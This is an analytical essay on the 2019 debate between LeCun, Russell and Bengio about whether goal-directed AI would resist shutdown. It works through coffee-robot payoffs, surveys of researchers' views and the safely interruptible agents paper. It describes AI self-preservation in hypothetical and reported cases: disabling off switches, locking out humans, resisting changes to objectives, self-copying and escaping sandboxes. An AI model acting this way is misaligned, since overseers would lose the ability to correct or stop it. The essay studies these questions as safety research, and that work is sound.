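LeCun and Zador published their *Scientific American* article on 26 September 2019. When LeCun shared it on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds wrote that a capable AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with that goal. Olds added that LeCun had often explained why people shouldn't worry about AI but, as far as he had seen, had never addressed this point directly.

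Ben Pace of the forum LessWrong preserved the discussion in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Russell contributed a version of the coffee robot as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decision-making that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of every result and the reward the agent receives. In his example, the agent gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. A human has some probability, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best solution necessarily includes pressing the button, although nobody has given the agent hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. He thought the point "cannot be addressed" because it was a simple mathematical observation.

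Bengio asked LeCun what he made of this. LeCun named the argument, "instrumental convergence", and gave five answers.

1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears, and you can turn it off.
2. Only somebody "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Designers would also include a way to add new terms later, to correct bad behaviour that they had not foreseen, as education and laws do for people.
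4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs make it vulnerable to attack.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, will win if it has similar computing resources.

LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence, but that it would matter only in "a fantasy world" where engineers could design superintelligent machines yet would give them moronic objectives with no safeguards. Later in the thread, he added that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones.

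In his first answer, LeCun grants a point he had seemed to deny for years, that a machine can have a motive to preserve itself without evolution or special design putting it there. If the robot's self-preservation disappears when the coffee arrives, the robot must have had it until then. The rest of the dispute is about how strong the motive is and whether people can control it.

### The coffee robot in numbers

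Russell gave no figures, but some simple ones show what each man got right. Suppose a cup of coffee is worth 1 to the robot if fetched without delay, and each step of delay multiplies that value by 0.999. Models of this kind usually include such a discount. There is a 1 per cent chance that the human switches the robot off before it reaches the kitchen. Pressing the button removes this risk but takes one step.

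If the robot ignores the button, it gets the coffee 99 times in 100, for an average score of 0.99. If it presses the button, it always gets the coffee, but one step late, for a score of 0.999, so it presses. LeCun's second answer is that the designers can prevent this with a simple safeguard term that subtracts points for pressing. He is right in this example, because pressing gains the robot only 0.009 and any larger penalty removes the incentive.

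But suppose the robot can also stop the human from reaching the switch by locking the kitchen door behind it, an option the designers did not think of. This takes two steps, so the coffee is then worth 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998, which is still more than the 0.99 the robot would get by leaving the human alone.

| What the robot does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 0.990 |
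| Presses the button, no penalty | 0.999 |
| Presses the button, penalty of 0.01 | 0.989 |
| Locks the door in two steps, no penalty | 0.998 |

With these figures, the robot gains from any method that is certain to prevent shutdown and takes ten steps or fewer, so a list of forbidden actions has to cover every such method. Russell often makes this argument about objectives in general. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his view that nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are.

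LeCun could reply that the designers should penalise the result rather than the action. If the robot lost more than 1 point whenever the human could not reach the switch, it would gain nothing from locking doors, since a cup of coffee is worth at most 1. This is a much better safeguard than a ban on one button, but the designers now have to define the result. A robot that loses points whenever nobody can reach its switch might wake its owner at night so that someone can, and one that loses points only when it causes the problem needs a definition of "cause". Either robot might also leave the switch alone and persuade the human not to use it.

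Russell's claim also needs qualifying. Because pressing the button uses up a step, it is worthwhile only if the risk of shutdown is greater than 0.1 per cent. If the risk were one in two thousand, leaving the human alone would be worth 0.9995 and pressing the button only 0.999. Russell's phrase "however small" is therefore true only if pressing loses nothing, as seems to be the case in his example. Real actions nearly always involve some loss, so a robot with this objective would accept very small risks to the coffee, although Russell had said in *Vanity Fair* that it must counter any risk at all.

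Zador also questioned whether switching off the human was optimal, since humans might retaliate or build "protector robots" to defend people against other robots. In the example, if pressing the button carried even a 1 per cent chance of retaliation that stopped the coffee, the value of pressing it would fall to about 0.989, and the robot would do better to leave the human alone. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, like someone who denies that 2 + 2 is 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador thought a better comparison was finding two numbers that add up to 4. He likened the killer robot to the answer 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the most natural solution.

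LeCun had said that machines would not protect themselves unless designers built the drive in, and a single counterexample, however artificial, refutes that. But it does not show how common such behaviour would be in machines that people actually build, or that these machines would usually protect themselves by killing. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could simply put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wanted to avoid.

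LeCun's first answer works if the robot's only task is to deliver one cup, because it gains nothing by staying on afterwards. But owners would probably want coffee every day. If the robot expects to deliver one cup a day indefinitely, and each day's delay multiplies a cup's value by 0.999, its future deliveries are worth 1,000 cups. A 1 per cent risk of permanent shutdown now reduces that value by 10 cups. If the robot can remove the risk by spending a day working on the switch instead of delivering coffee, it gains 9 cups overall, and a penalty of 0.01 is too small to change its choice. Trading programs and the systems that choose what people see on Facebook also have open-ended tasks.

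His remark about weak instrumental goals also fits the case of a single cup of coffee. The final goal, fetching the coffee, is worth 1, while the instrumental goal of staying on is worth only 0.009 because the robot is so unlikely to be switched off. But if the human is 90 per cent likely to switch it off, removing that danger is worth 0.899, nearly as much as the coffee. The robot's motive to stay on therefore grows with the likelihood that people will switch it off.

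LeCun supported the remark by pointing to orangutans' lack of interest in dominance, but this could equally mean that dominance is of little use to them. Elsewhere in the thread, he wrote that laws make people adopt instrumental subgoals such as "don't steal" to avoid punishment. If instrumental goals were as weak as he suggested, the laws he trusted to control companies would not work very well.

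### Changing the objective, and calling in a second machine

LeCun put much of his trust in people's ability to correct a machine later. *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017), his slides for a January 2017 talk, had shown an objective with two parts, one hardwired and immutable and the other trainable. In the thread he explained that the trainable part would let the machine's handlers teach it to behave without reprogramming it. He expected machines to be far easier to control than people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, whereas societies can influence people only from the outside.

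Being able to change a machine's objective is a real advantage that parents and legislators lack, but it depends on the machine accepting the change. If a new term in the objective would mean fewer cups of coffee, the robot has the same reason to avoid it as the chess robot had to resist becoming a draughts player. Designers could not rely on correcting the robot unless they had first built it not to resist correction.

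LeCun's fourth answer was about a machine's power rather than its motives. In comments that appear in Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, he argued that heat limits how much computing fits into a given space, so a smarter machine will be larger, use more electricity and be easier to attack. He is probably right that a large data centre is hard to hide. However, a machine that needs a lot of electricity and can foresee an attack on its supply has more reason to protect that supply. If it succeeded, it would do so because it could plan, whatever its size.

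LeCun's fifth answer, defensive systems, grew out of the 2016 joke, but this time he was serious. He said these systems would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over AI systems. Bengio took Russell to mean that they could make things worse, since they would have weapons and might also have badly specified goals. They would also have Omohundro's problem, because a machine built to destroy another machine can't do so if someone switches it off first.

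LeCun also suggested using AI to write better objectives. If people could build systems clever enough to foil human attempts to set their goals, he argued, they could build equally powerful systems to set those goals. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images or other data and a second, the discriminator, judges whether they look real. Bengio, who had introduced this method with colleagues in 2014, replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the other network keeps optimising against it, that network ends up producing a single kind of output that the judge happens to rate as real. In the same way, a machine might find behaviour that the goal-setting AI rated highly but people disapproved of.

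### Who would leave out the brakes

LeCun returned to the car comparison in the thread. He wrote that worrying about these machines was like saying that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as not to include brakes. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi agreed that it would be odd to build a robot that could kill people without teaching it that coffee is not worth a human life. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many such caveats to write down, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have got it right.

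Russell replied that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time. He used the term "standard model" for AI that assumes a fixed, known objective, and his examples included systems that choose social media posts to maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since Facebook had dropped the objective because it was wrong, after giving it to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story "unremarkable", because the company had noticed bad side effects and corrected them.

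Capable people at Facebook, LeCun's own company, had deployed a harmful objective, so his confidence that nobody would do this looks misplaced. But the case is poor evidence that machines would resist correction. The feed did nothing to stop Facebook's staff from replacing its objective when they chose to, which is what LeCun expected of AI in general.

He then listed what he and Russell might agree on: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change; people must change them whenever bad effects emerge; and people should be able to train minor aspects by simple interaction. He thought they might disagree about the risk of accidentally producing a powerful system with a bad objective that was "(somehow) un-modifiable". According to the instrumental argument, the objective could be hard to modify because the machine itself may resist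 the change.

LeCun also claimed that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody created oil companies to endanger humanity, he wrote, but they pursued profit, planned for global warming decades in advance and defeated the people who tried to stop them. This is a strong reply to the claim about design, but it is weaker evidence about how AI without an evolutionary past would behave, because the people who ran those companies had the usual human motives for keeping their jobs and money.

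LeCun's best objection was that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, he wrote, and it then carried out its task without regard to that objective, so it could not "spontaneously deviate" from what it had learned. Machines that devised new strategies to pursue an objective existed only in games and simple simulations. Until somebody had at least the beginning of a design for such a machine outside those settings, he thought, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". Nearly every AI product then on sale was a trained program that no longer used its objective, and such a program does not satisfy the premises of Russell's example. Russell replied that one need not know how a future system will achieve its objective to see that a more capable system with a wrong objective would be a problem.

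Bengio, who moderated the exchange, took a position between them. He thought it was not clear that people could solve the problem of misaligned values, but reasonable to think they would be able to in future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of success, while Russell was not willing to take such a risk with human existence. The figure was Bengio's guess at their view, but it shows why people who agree about the probability can disagree about what to do, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of everyone alive dying amounts on average to nearly eight million deaths.

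Bengio also asked how anyone could guarantee that not one person would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed. He worried that as companies, governments and AI systems grew more powerful, they would more easily exploit the gaps in their rules, and that their mistakes would do more damage and leave less time to react. LeCun's comparison with early cars and jets does not answer this worry, because each crash harmed a limited number of people and engineers could then build a safer model.

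In the thread, Bengio liked Russell's proposal for a machine that is uncertain about its objective and avoids actions that might hurt people. Russell later argued in *Dædalus* that such uncertainty would make machines more controllable and deferential. Bengio had also endorsed Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, calling it "essential reading if you care about our future" in a blurb reproduced on the blog TurnTrout. By 2023, Digital Trends was describing LeCun's views on existential risk as in stark contrast to those of Bengio and Hinton.

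### What LeCun said afterwards

LeCun was still giving his second answer in 2023, when Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* quoted him as saying that people "are not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they have not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. Three years later, when OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, he called those sandboxes horribly designed. The agents did not have infinite power, but a leading company had failed to take the precaution he had expected everyone to take.

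He also told the BBC in 2023 that even a very advanced AI would run in a data centre with an off switch. He concluded, as quoted in Mogg's *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*, that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". Russell had answered the point about the off switch in 2019, writing that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of it, and that people could no more rely on turning the machine off than they could beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". His argument assumes a machine that is much better than people at planning, so it hardly applies to weaker systems, which operators can still switch off. LeCun's advice not to build an unsafe system is sound if developers can tell that the system is unsafe before they have built it.

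The objection about angels has become outdated faster. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which LeCun said human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years. In their 2026 interview, LeCun and Manyika discussed systems that use a world model to plan how to reach a specified target state. Such a system is close to the machine LeCun had said in 2019 nobody knew how to design, and he said he was devoting all his efforts to the kind of prediction it needs.

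LeCun had sketched the objective for such a machine in a 2022 design paper, which a critic discusses in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The intrinsic cost module contains the machine's basic drives, which engineers can hardwire. LeCun's examples include feeling good around humans, to motivate social behaviour, and feeling good when people nearby are joyful, to motivate empathy. The machine could also feel good when it influences the state of the world and when it has a full supply of energy, a drive he labelled "hunger/satiety". There are sensible reasons to want a robot that recharges itself, but hunger was among the human drives that, according to *Vanity Fair*, LeCun had said robots would not have.

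## Other researchers' reasons and two surveys from 2016

Several researchers besides LeCun and Brooks published reasons for calm between 2014 and 2017, but they did not usually make the argument about evolution. They more often said that AI programs lack autonomy, that dangerous machines are a long way off, or that engineers can keep control of what they build. The roboticist Sabine Hauert wrote in *Nature* in 2015 that she and her colleagues spent dinner parties "explaining that we are not evil". Sean Welsh, a doctoral student in robot ethics, quoted her that December in the World Economic Forum's *Should we be concerned about the safety of AI and robotics?*.

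### Intelligence without autonomy

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered Musk and Hawking in a December 2014 essay. Extracts appear in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He thought the popular fear of AI was wrong because it equates intelligence with autonomy. He wrote that expecting an AI to start doing what it wants is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations.

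In a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni (2017) explained what he meant by autonomy using a table with intelligence along one side and autonomy along the other. Teenagers drinking on a Saturday night, in his example, have a lot of autonomy and not much intelligence. AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol the year before, is intelligent within its game but can't decide to play a different one. Computer viruses have no intelligence, but they do damage because they copy themselves from machine to machine. Etzioni called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal notions", which sounds much like Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with autonomy in place of final goals.

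"Autonomy" can mean choosing one's goals or choosing how to reach them. Etzioni was right that AlphaGo will never switch to poker on its own, but Omohundro's chess robot doesn't choose its game either. Both systems choose only how to reach the goals they are given.

Later in the same lecture, Etzioni gave an example of how much harm that can do. He imagined telling an assistant on his laptop to reduce the use of his hard drive. The assistant deletes a dataset that took years to assemble and had no backup, along with a funding proposal and every copy of it, then reports that it has finished. It has no will of its own in Etzioni's sense, since it does exactly what he told it to do, but it uses a method he would have forbidden if he had thought of it. Russell had warned about this kind of omission. Etzioni blamed the machine's lack of common sense, which he called one of the hardest things to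 give a computer.

The LessWrong post *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* (2014) pointed out that in 1994 Etzioni had co-written one of the most widely read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety.

In his article, Welsh made an argument closer to Brooks's. He wrote that nobody had much idea how to make a robot "want" or "feel" anything, and that chess programs just pick moves that optimise a value function, without caring whether they win. He expected robots to become "innocently dangerous idiot savants" sooner than malevolent overlords. Bostrom was worried about something very close to these savants.

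### Replication and the order to survive

Jeff Hawkins designed the PalmPilot and later founded the company Numenta to study how the brain's cortex works. He told a Silicon Valley conference in 2014 that AI isn't inherently dangerous but that the ability to self-replicate is, according to a summary in the trade publication *EE Times* that the blog post *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014) reproduces.

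Hawkins expected to finish reverse-engineering the cortex in less than five years. That was far too optimistic, but it means his reassurance was about what intelligent machines would be like, not when they would arrive.

Replication is closely connected to LeCun's argument. Things that copy themselves with small variations undergo natural selection, and the ones that are better at surviving leave more copies. A machine that never copies itself doesn't undergo this process, so it can't evolve a drive to survive. But the chess robot in Omohundro's paper, which has no drive to reproduce, copies itself onto other computers so that a copy could go on playing chess if somebody destroyed the original. Even if engineers don't make replication one of a machine's goals, a program that can plan, read its own files and use a network may be able to copy itself whenever copying would help.

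The roboticist Joshua Bongard made a related assumption in one of the 2015 Edge.org essays that MIRI excerpted. He thought the danger from a thinking machine would depend on how much leeway people gave it in fulfilling the goals they set. He expected a machine told to pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt "the best way possible" to be useful but dull. If a machine were instead told to "survive, reproduce, and improve the best way possible", he thought researchers could learn a great deal from it, but that humans would probably have very little time to do so.

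Like LeCun, Bongard assumed that a machine would try to survive only if people asked it to. But a widget machine that can plan and has that much leeway might also keep people from stopping the belt.

In the same collection, Danny Hillis, a computer scientist who designed parallel supercomputers, expected the opposite of what LeCun expected. He wrote that thinking machines would be "ambitious, hungry for power—both physical and computational". He compared them to governments and corporations, which people design to serve the common good but which then develop goals of their own. People staff those organisations, so the comparison has the same weakness as Omohundro's examples of committees and companies.

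### Limits on ability and distance in time

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, summarised Bostrom's book as a story in three parts in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future (Op-Ed)*, an essay published on the website Live Science on 28 January 2015. First, scientists and engineers improve computers. Then programs reach human-level intelligence and improve themselves very rapidly, in an "intelligence explosion". Finally, a single superintelligence outmanoeuvres humanity. Littman agreed that the first part was happening and called the last one "a philosophical romp". He objected to the intelligence explosion because he thought it contradicted what computer scientists know.

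Littman first gave physical and economic reasons. Faster computers need factories and materials as well as clever designs, production costs have risen along with speed, and quantum physics limits how quickly a transistor can work. His next reason came from the theory of computation, where many of the problems that people associate with intelligence are NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all the others. Littman wrote that people manage because "we cheat", by which he meant that they build a cartoonish model of the part of the world they care about and give up some accuracy to get an answer.

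This is a good objection to stories about machines that foresee everything. But a machine can cheat as well. Nobody can search chess to the end, and chess programs still beat every human player because their shortcuts are better than ours. A planning machine would need only a more useful simplified model than its opponents have. (Littman's example of a hard problem, factoring large numbers, was also unfortunate, since nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete and most specialists doubt that it is.)

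The argument about survival does not depend on an intelligence explosion either, and Littman did not discuss why a machine might resist being switched off. He ended by dismissing "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us". A month earlier, two writers who took the danger seriously had written in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that nobody should expect a machine to "wake up" and want to wipe people out, and that the concern was human extinction as a side effect.

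Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, rejected the same story about runaway growth in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (2014). The summary above the article says that "doomsayers" are wrong to believe machines will grow cleverer and cleverer, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, until they reach a singularity and overwhelm humanity. This claim is again about how able machines will become.

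Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of the online-course company Coursera, made the best-known comparison for the view that the worry is premature. In Etzioni's paraphrase, Ng said that working to prevent AI from turning evil is like disrupting the space programme to prevent overpopulation on Mars. "Turning evil" describes malevolent AI, but the point about timing would apply equally to an indifferent machine. The comparison suits a danger that grows slowly and visibly, as overcrowding on Mars would over decades, but it suits AI less well if the first serious failure could be irreversible.

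How long the preparations would take also matters, as MIRI had argued in its reply to Brooks. The two writers in the World Economic Forum article expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted to start the research early because they thought it would take several decades.

Etzioni also argued that AI was far off, and he offered some evidence. In 2014 he wrote that programs could not pass a fourth-grade science test. In an October 2016 interview with Scientific American, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he described a $50,000 prize that his institute had offered for software that could pass an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams had worked on it for several months, and none scored above 60 per cent, even on the multiple-choice questions. Language models now answer school science questions easily, so this evidence stopped holding within ten years.

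In the same interview he put the existential risks "decades away if not centuries away". He said it was "absolutely" possible that AI could doom the human race within a thousand years, though he didn't want this to distract people from jobs and weapons. His disagreement with Bostrom was therefore smaller than his essay on autonomy suggested, since if a lack of autonomy made intelligent machines permanently safe, they would still be safe in a thousand years.

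### Limits and off switches

Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), came closest of these researchers to the instrumental argument. In a 2015 essay for Edge.org, he broke an intelligence explosion into four steps. A system would have to run experiments on the world, discover simplifications that make reasoning feasible, design new computing mechanisms and algorithms, and then grant those mechanisms the autonomy and resources to do the same. He thought only the last step was dangerous, and proposed to control it by limiting the resources a system can give to whatever it designs.

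Dietterich knew that some people expected a "devious" system to talk its way past the limits. He replied that this made great science fiction, but that in practice it is easy to limit what a new system may use, and that engineers do so every day when they test devices and algorithms. This directly denies the instrumental argument's assumption that the machine will be able to get what it has reason to seek. However, the devices that engineers had tested by 2015 were not trying to get round their limits. Everyday experience with them shows that limits hold against accidents, but it is much weaker evidence that limits would hold against a system that looks for ways past them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

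Etzioni also wanted engineers to build in protection. In the 2017 lecture, he proposed an "impregnable" off switch for every AI system and illustrated it with HAL, the film computer that refuses an order while it is killing the crew. He didn't say why a real machine would attack its switch, although the switch would need to be impregnable only if something might attack it. He had suggested "AI guardians" to *Scientific American*, meaning programs that check whether other programs are obeying the law. The guardian would monitor a loan-processing program for discrimination, a much more modest job than the one LeCun gave his defensive machines.

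The three questions from the opening section have much the same answers for all these researchers. None presented survival as a means to some other goal, although Dietterich considered a system that tries to get more resources. None denied the inference that a system with a goal would protect itself. Those who addressed the argument at all denied one of its premises. Littman, Winfield and Ng doubted that machines would be capable enough, at least for a long time, while Dietterich trusted engineers to keep machines from acting on what they worked out. Etzioni's point about autonomy and Hawkins's about replication, like LeCun's about evolution, apply to final goals but not to instrumental ones.

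Most of them also said who they were answering, mainly Musk, Hawking, Hollywood and the newspapers. Littman, who did name Bostrom, wrote because some of his colleagues had signed an open letter on safe AI and headlines had presented it as a prediction of doom.

### The poll of AAAI fellows

Essays come from people who want to publish an opinion, so they are a poor guide to what most researchers thought. Etzioni tried to find out by polling fellows of AAAI, who are chosen for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, describes the poll on its page *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 fellows for him, and 80 of them (41 per cent) replied.

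The survey had one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?", and included Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody chose the next 10 years. Six fellows (7.5 per cent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 per cent) chose never.

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. The poll had not asked about threats, so a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and feared it would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2500 and welcomed it.

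Russell, one of the 54, had answered "more than 25 years" and then found his reply counted as evidence that experts weren't worried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, responded with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They accused Etzioni of ignoring why Bostrom's book was influential, which was its account of how superintelligent AI could do great harm and why people should start work early. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a breakthrough was near. Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and Dafoe and Russell replied that by this logic people should ignore climate change. They noted that his headline could equally have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

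Etzioni had also complained that people who predict doom forget the lives AI could save, for instance by preventing medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared his complaint to telling engineers who study reactor meltdowns that they have forgotten about cheap electricity.

Dafoe and Russell's argument was weaker when they cited Bostrom's own survey against Etzioni's. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, including the highly cited researchers whose forecasts MIRI had used in its reply to Brooks. The experts expected superintelligence within 30 years of human-level machine intelligence, itself probably decades away, so Dafoe and Russell were right that the two surveys were consistent. They also reported that among the hundred most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who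 replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But only 29 of those hundred had replied, as Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

In a conciliatory reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that time would tell about the rest. He did not address the complaint that his question had left out risk. He had also described the poll loosely, telling *Scientific American* that he had asked when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense", a much lower threshold than the one the fellows had been given. Readers of the interview would have thought that the experts expected even human-level AI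 to take more than 25 years.

### Russell's argument in front of machine learning researchers

A better survey was already under way when Etzioni published his. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21 per cent) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The paper is best known for its forecasts, but it also tabulates answers about Russell's comment on Edge.org.

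AI Impacts' public *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows the passage that the researchers read. It opened with Russell's remark that the main concern was not "spooky emergent consciousness", and it included the points about self-preservation as a means to an assigned task and about omitted variables. Respondents then answered three questions.

| Question | Lowest answer | | | | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
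| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem: 11% | Not important: 19% | Moderately important: 31% | Very important: 34% | Among the most important in the field: 5% |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less: 22% | Less: 41% | As valuable: 28% | More: 7% | Much more: 1.4% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier: 7% | Easier: 19% | As hard: 42% | Harder: 23% | Much harder: 10% |

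Seventy per cent of these researchers thought the argument pointed to a problem that was at least moderately important. Only 11 per cent called it "not a real problem", the answer one would expect from someone who agreed with LeCun's remark that year about "a complete fallacy". The AAAI poll could not have measured this, because the fellows read a definition of superintelligence but no argument about what it might do. Its higher response rate therefore doesn't make it better evidence on this question.

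Sixty-three per cent, however, thought the problem was less valuable to work on at present than other problems in AI. Many respondents must therefore have thought the problem was real but could wait, which is close to what LeCun told Reddit users in 2014 and to what Ng meant about Mars. Three-quarters thought it was at least as hard as other problems in AI, which gives less support to the researchers who trusted engineers to deal with it in the course of their ordinary work.

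In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results, Katja Grace wrote that there was "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". This somewhat overstates the support for the premises, because the survey did not ask about them separately. A researcher who accepted the warning about King Midas but rejected the remark on survival could still have answered "very important". The 70 per cent is strong evidence that most respondents did not dismiss the passage as a story about evil robots, but weaker evidence that they agreed a machine would protect itself.

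The same page helps show how typical LeCun and Brooks were. Some respondents were asked whether the public's concerns came from misunderstandings of AI research, and 74 of them described the misunderstandings they thought most important. One person sorted the replies and another checked the sorting. A reply could go into more than one category.

In the largest specific category, thirteen of the 74 said that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the present rate of progress. Ten said that people overestimate the state of the art in other ways, and nine said that people underestimate the distance to general or open-ended abilities. Brooks made the same complaints. Eleven thought it a mistake to expect AI to control people or come into conflict with them, which could include LeCun's view. Six said that people wrongly expect AI to be human-like or sentient, five that people think AI will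 go outside its programming, and four that people confuse intelligence with something else, as Etzioni and Pinker had argued.

No category mentions evolution, although several of these answers could be based on an evolutionary reason. The respondents were describing other people's mistakes, not their own reasons for being unworried, so the numbers are only a rough guide. The numbers suggest that Brooks's doubts about timing were common among machine learning researchers and that LeCun's argument about drives was less common.

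### What response bias could do

Of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted, 21 per cent responded, and 70 per cent of those found the problem at least moderately important. That figure is misleading if the others would have rejected Russell's argument. For the figure across the whole group to be 50 per cent, it would have to be about 45 per cent among those who didn't respond. A gap of 25 points between people who fill in surveys and people who don't is large but not impossible.

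The survey's design made such a gap less likely. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, so researchers could not have accepted it because of strong feelings about AI risk. The welcome page said only that the survey concerned progress in AI and would take 12 minutes. The closing page, which people saw after answering, named MIRI as Grace's employer. Every tenth person who finished received $250, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to finish.

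Grace and colleagues also compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not responded. They don't explain why 406 is more than the survey's 352 respondents. They called the differences between the groups small, but non-respondents had spent an average of 11.1 years in the field, against 8.6 for respondents, and had about 65 per cent more citations. Etzioni's fellows were senior almost by definition, so the poll and the survey may partly have reached different generations. Citations and seniority did not predict when respondents expected machines to outperform people at everything, but nobody reported whether either predicted opinions of Russell's argument.

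Sampling error is a smaller concern. Each person answered a random subset of the questions, and the questionnaire's layout suggests that about half, or some 175 people, saw Russell's passage. With that many answers, the 70 per cent figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

The wording may have mattered more. Three of the answers to the importance question counted as agreement and only two as disagreement, so people who chose the middle answer because they had no firm view were counted as agreeing. If half of the "moderately important" answers came from such people, the share who really agreed would be closer to 55 per cent. The passage also carried the name of an author of the field's standard textbook. The designers were not neutral about the subject either, since they included Dafoe, who had helped Russell answer Etzioni, and the paper thanks Bostrom for inspiring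 the work. They addressed this well by publishing the full questionnaire, which lets critics judge the questions for themselves.

### The later surveys

Opinion on timing had changed little by the end of 2019, when another group surveyed AI and machine learning researchers. Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reported that they gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance by 2060 and were distinctly optimistic about its effect on society. Researchers can be this optimistic and still take Russell's problem seriously. In 2016 the median respondent had given a combined 45 per cent chance to good or extremely good results from machines that outperform people at everything, and a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad ones such as human extinction.

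Grace's group ran the survey again in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) has almost the same neutral welcome page as the 2016 questionnaire. In October 2023 the group expanded the survey from two publication venues to six and got 2,778 responses, nearly eight times as many as in 2016. The larger sample reduces sampling error, but it still leaves out the opinions of people who ignored the invitation.

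According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the 2023 respondents gave a probability of 5 per cent or more that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Dietterich, who was among the researchers the group had contacted, objected that questions framed like this promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. His criticism partly applies to the 2016 question about Russell too, because respondents read a short, well-written argument by a famous colleague and no reply to it. A fairer test would show half of them a reply such as LeCun's or Pinker's along with Russell's passage, and measure how many fewer called the problem important.

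## Whether having a goal gives a machine a reason to survive

A survey of researchers can't show whether Russell's argument was right. During the public dispute, a few researchers, including Russell, treated the question as a technical problem. They found that the answer depends on what the machine is trying to maximise, what it knows and what happens when somebody presses its off switch.

### Robots that learn to avoid interruptions

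In June 2016, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the report on AI predictions that Brooks cited, presented a paper called *Safely Interruptible Agents* at a conference. It begins with the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside, because the outdoor job is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. An outdoor job is therefore worth only 0.5 points on average, leaving aside the time it takes to go out, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Like the cleaning robot that learns to avoid a busy corridor, its rewards alone have taught it to avoid shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong warned that a system that learns this way might eventually disable the button used to shut it down.

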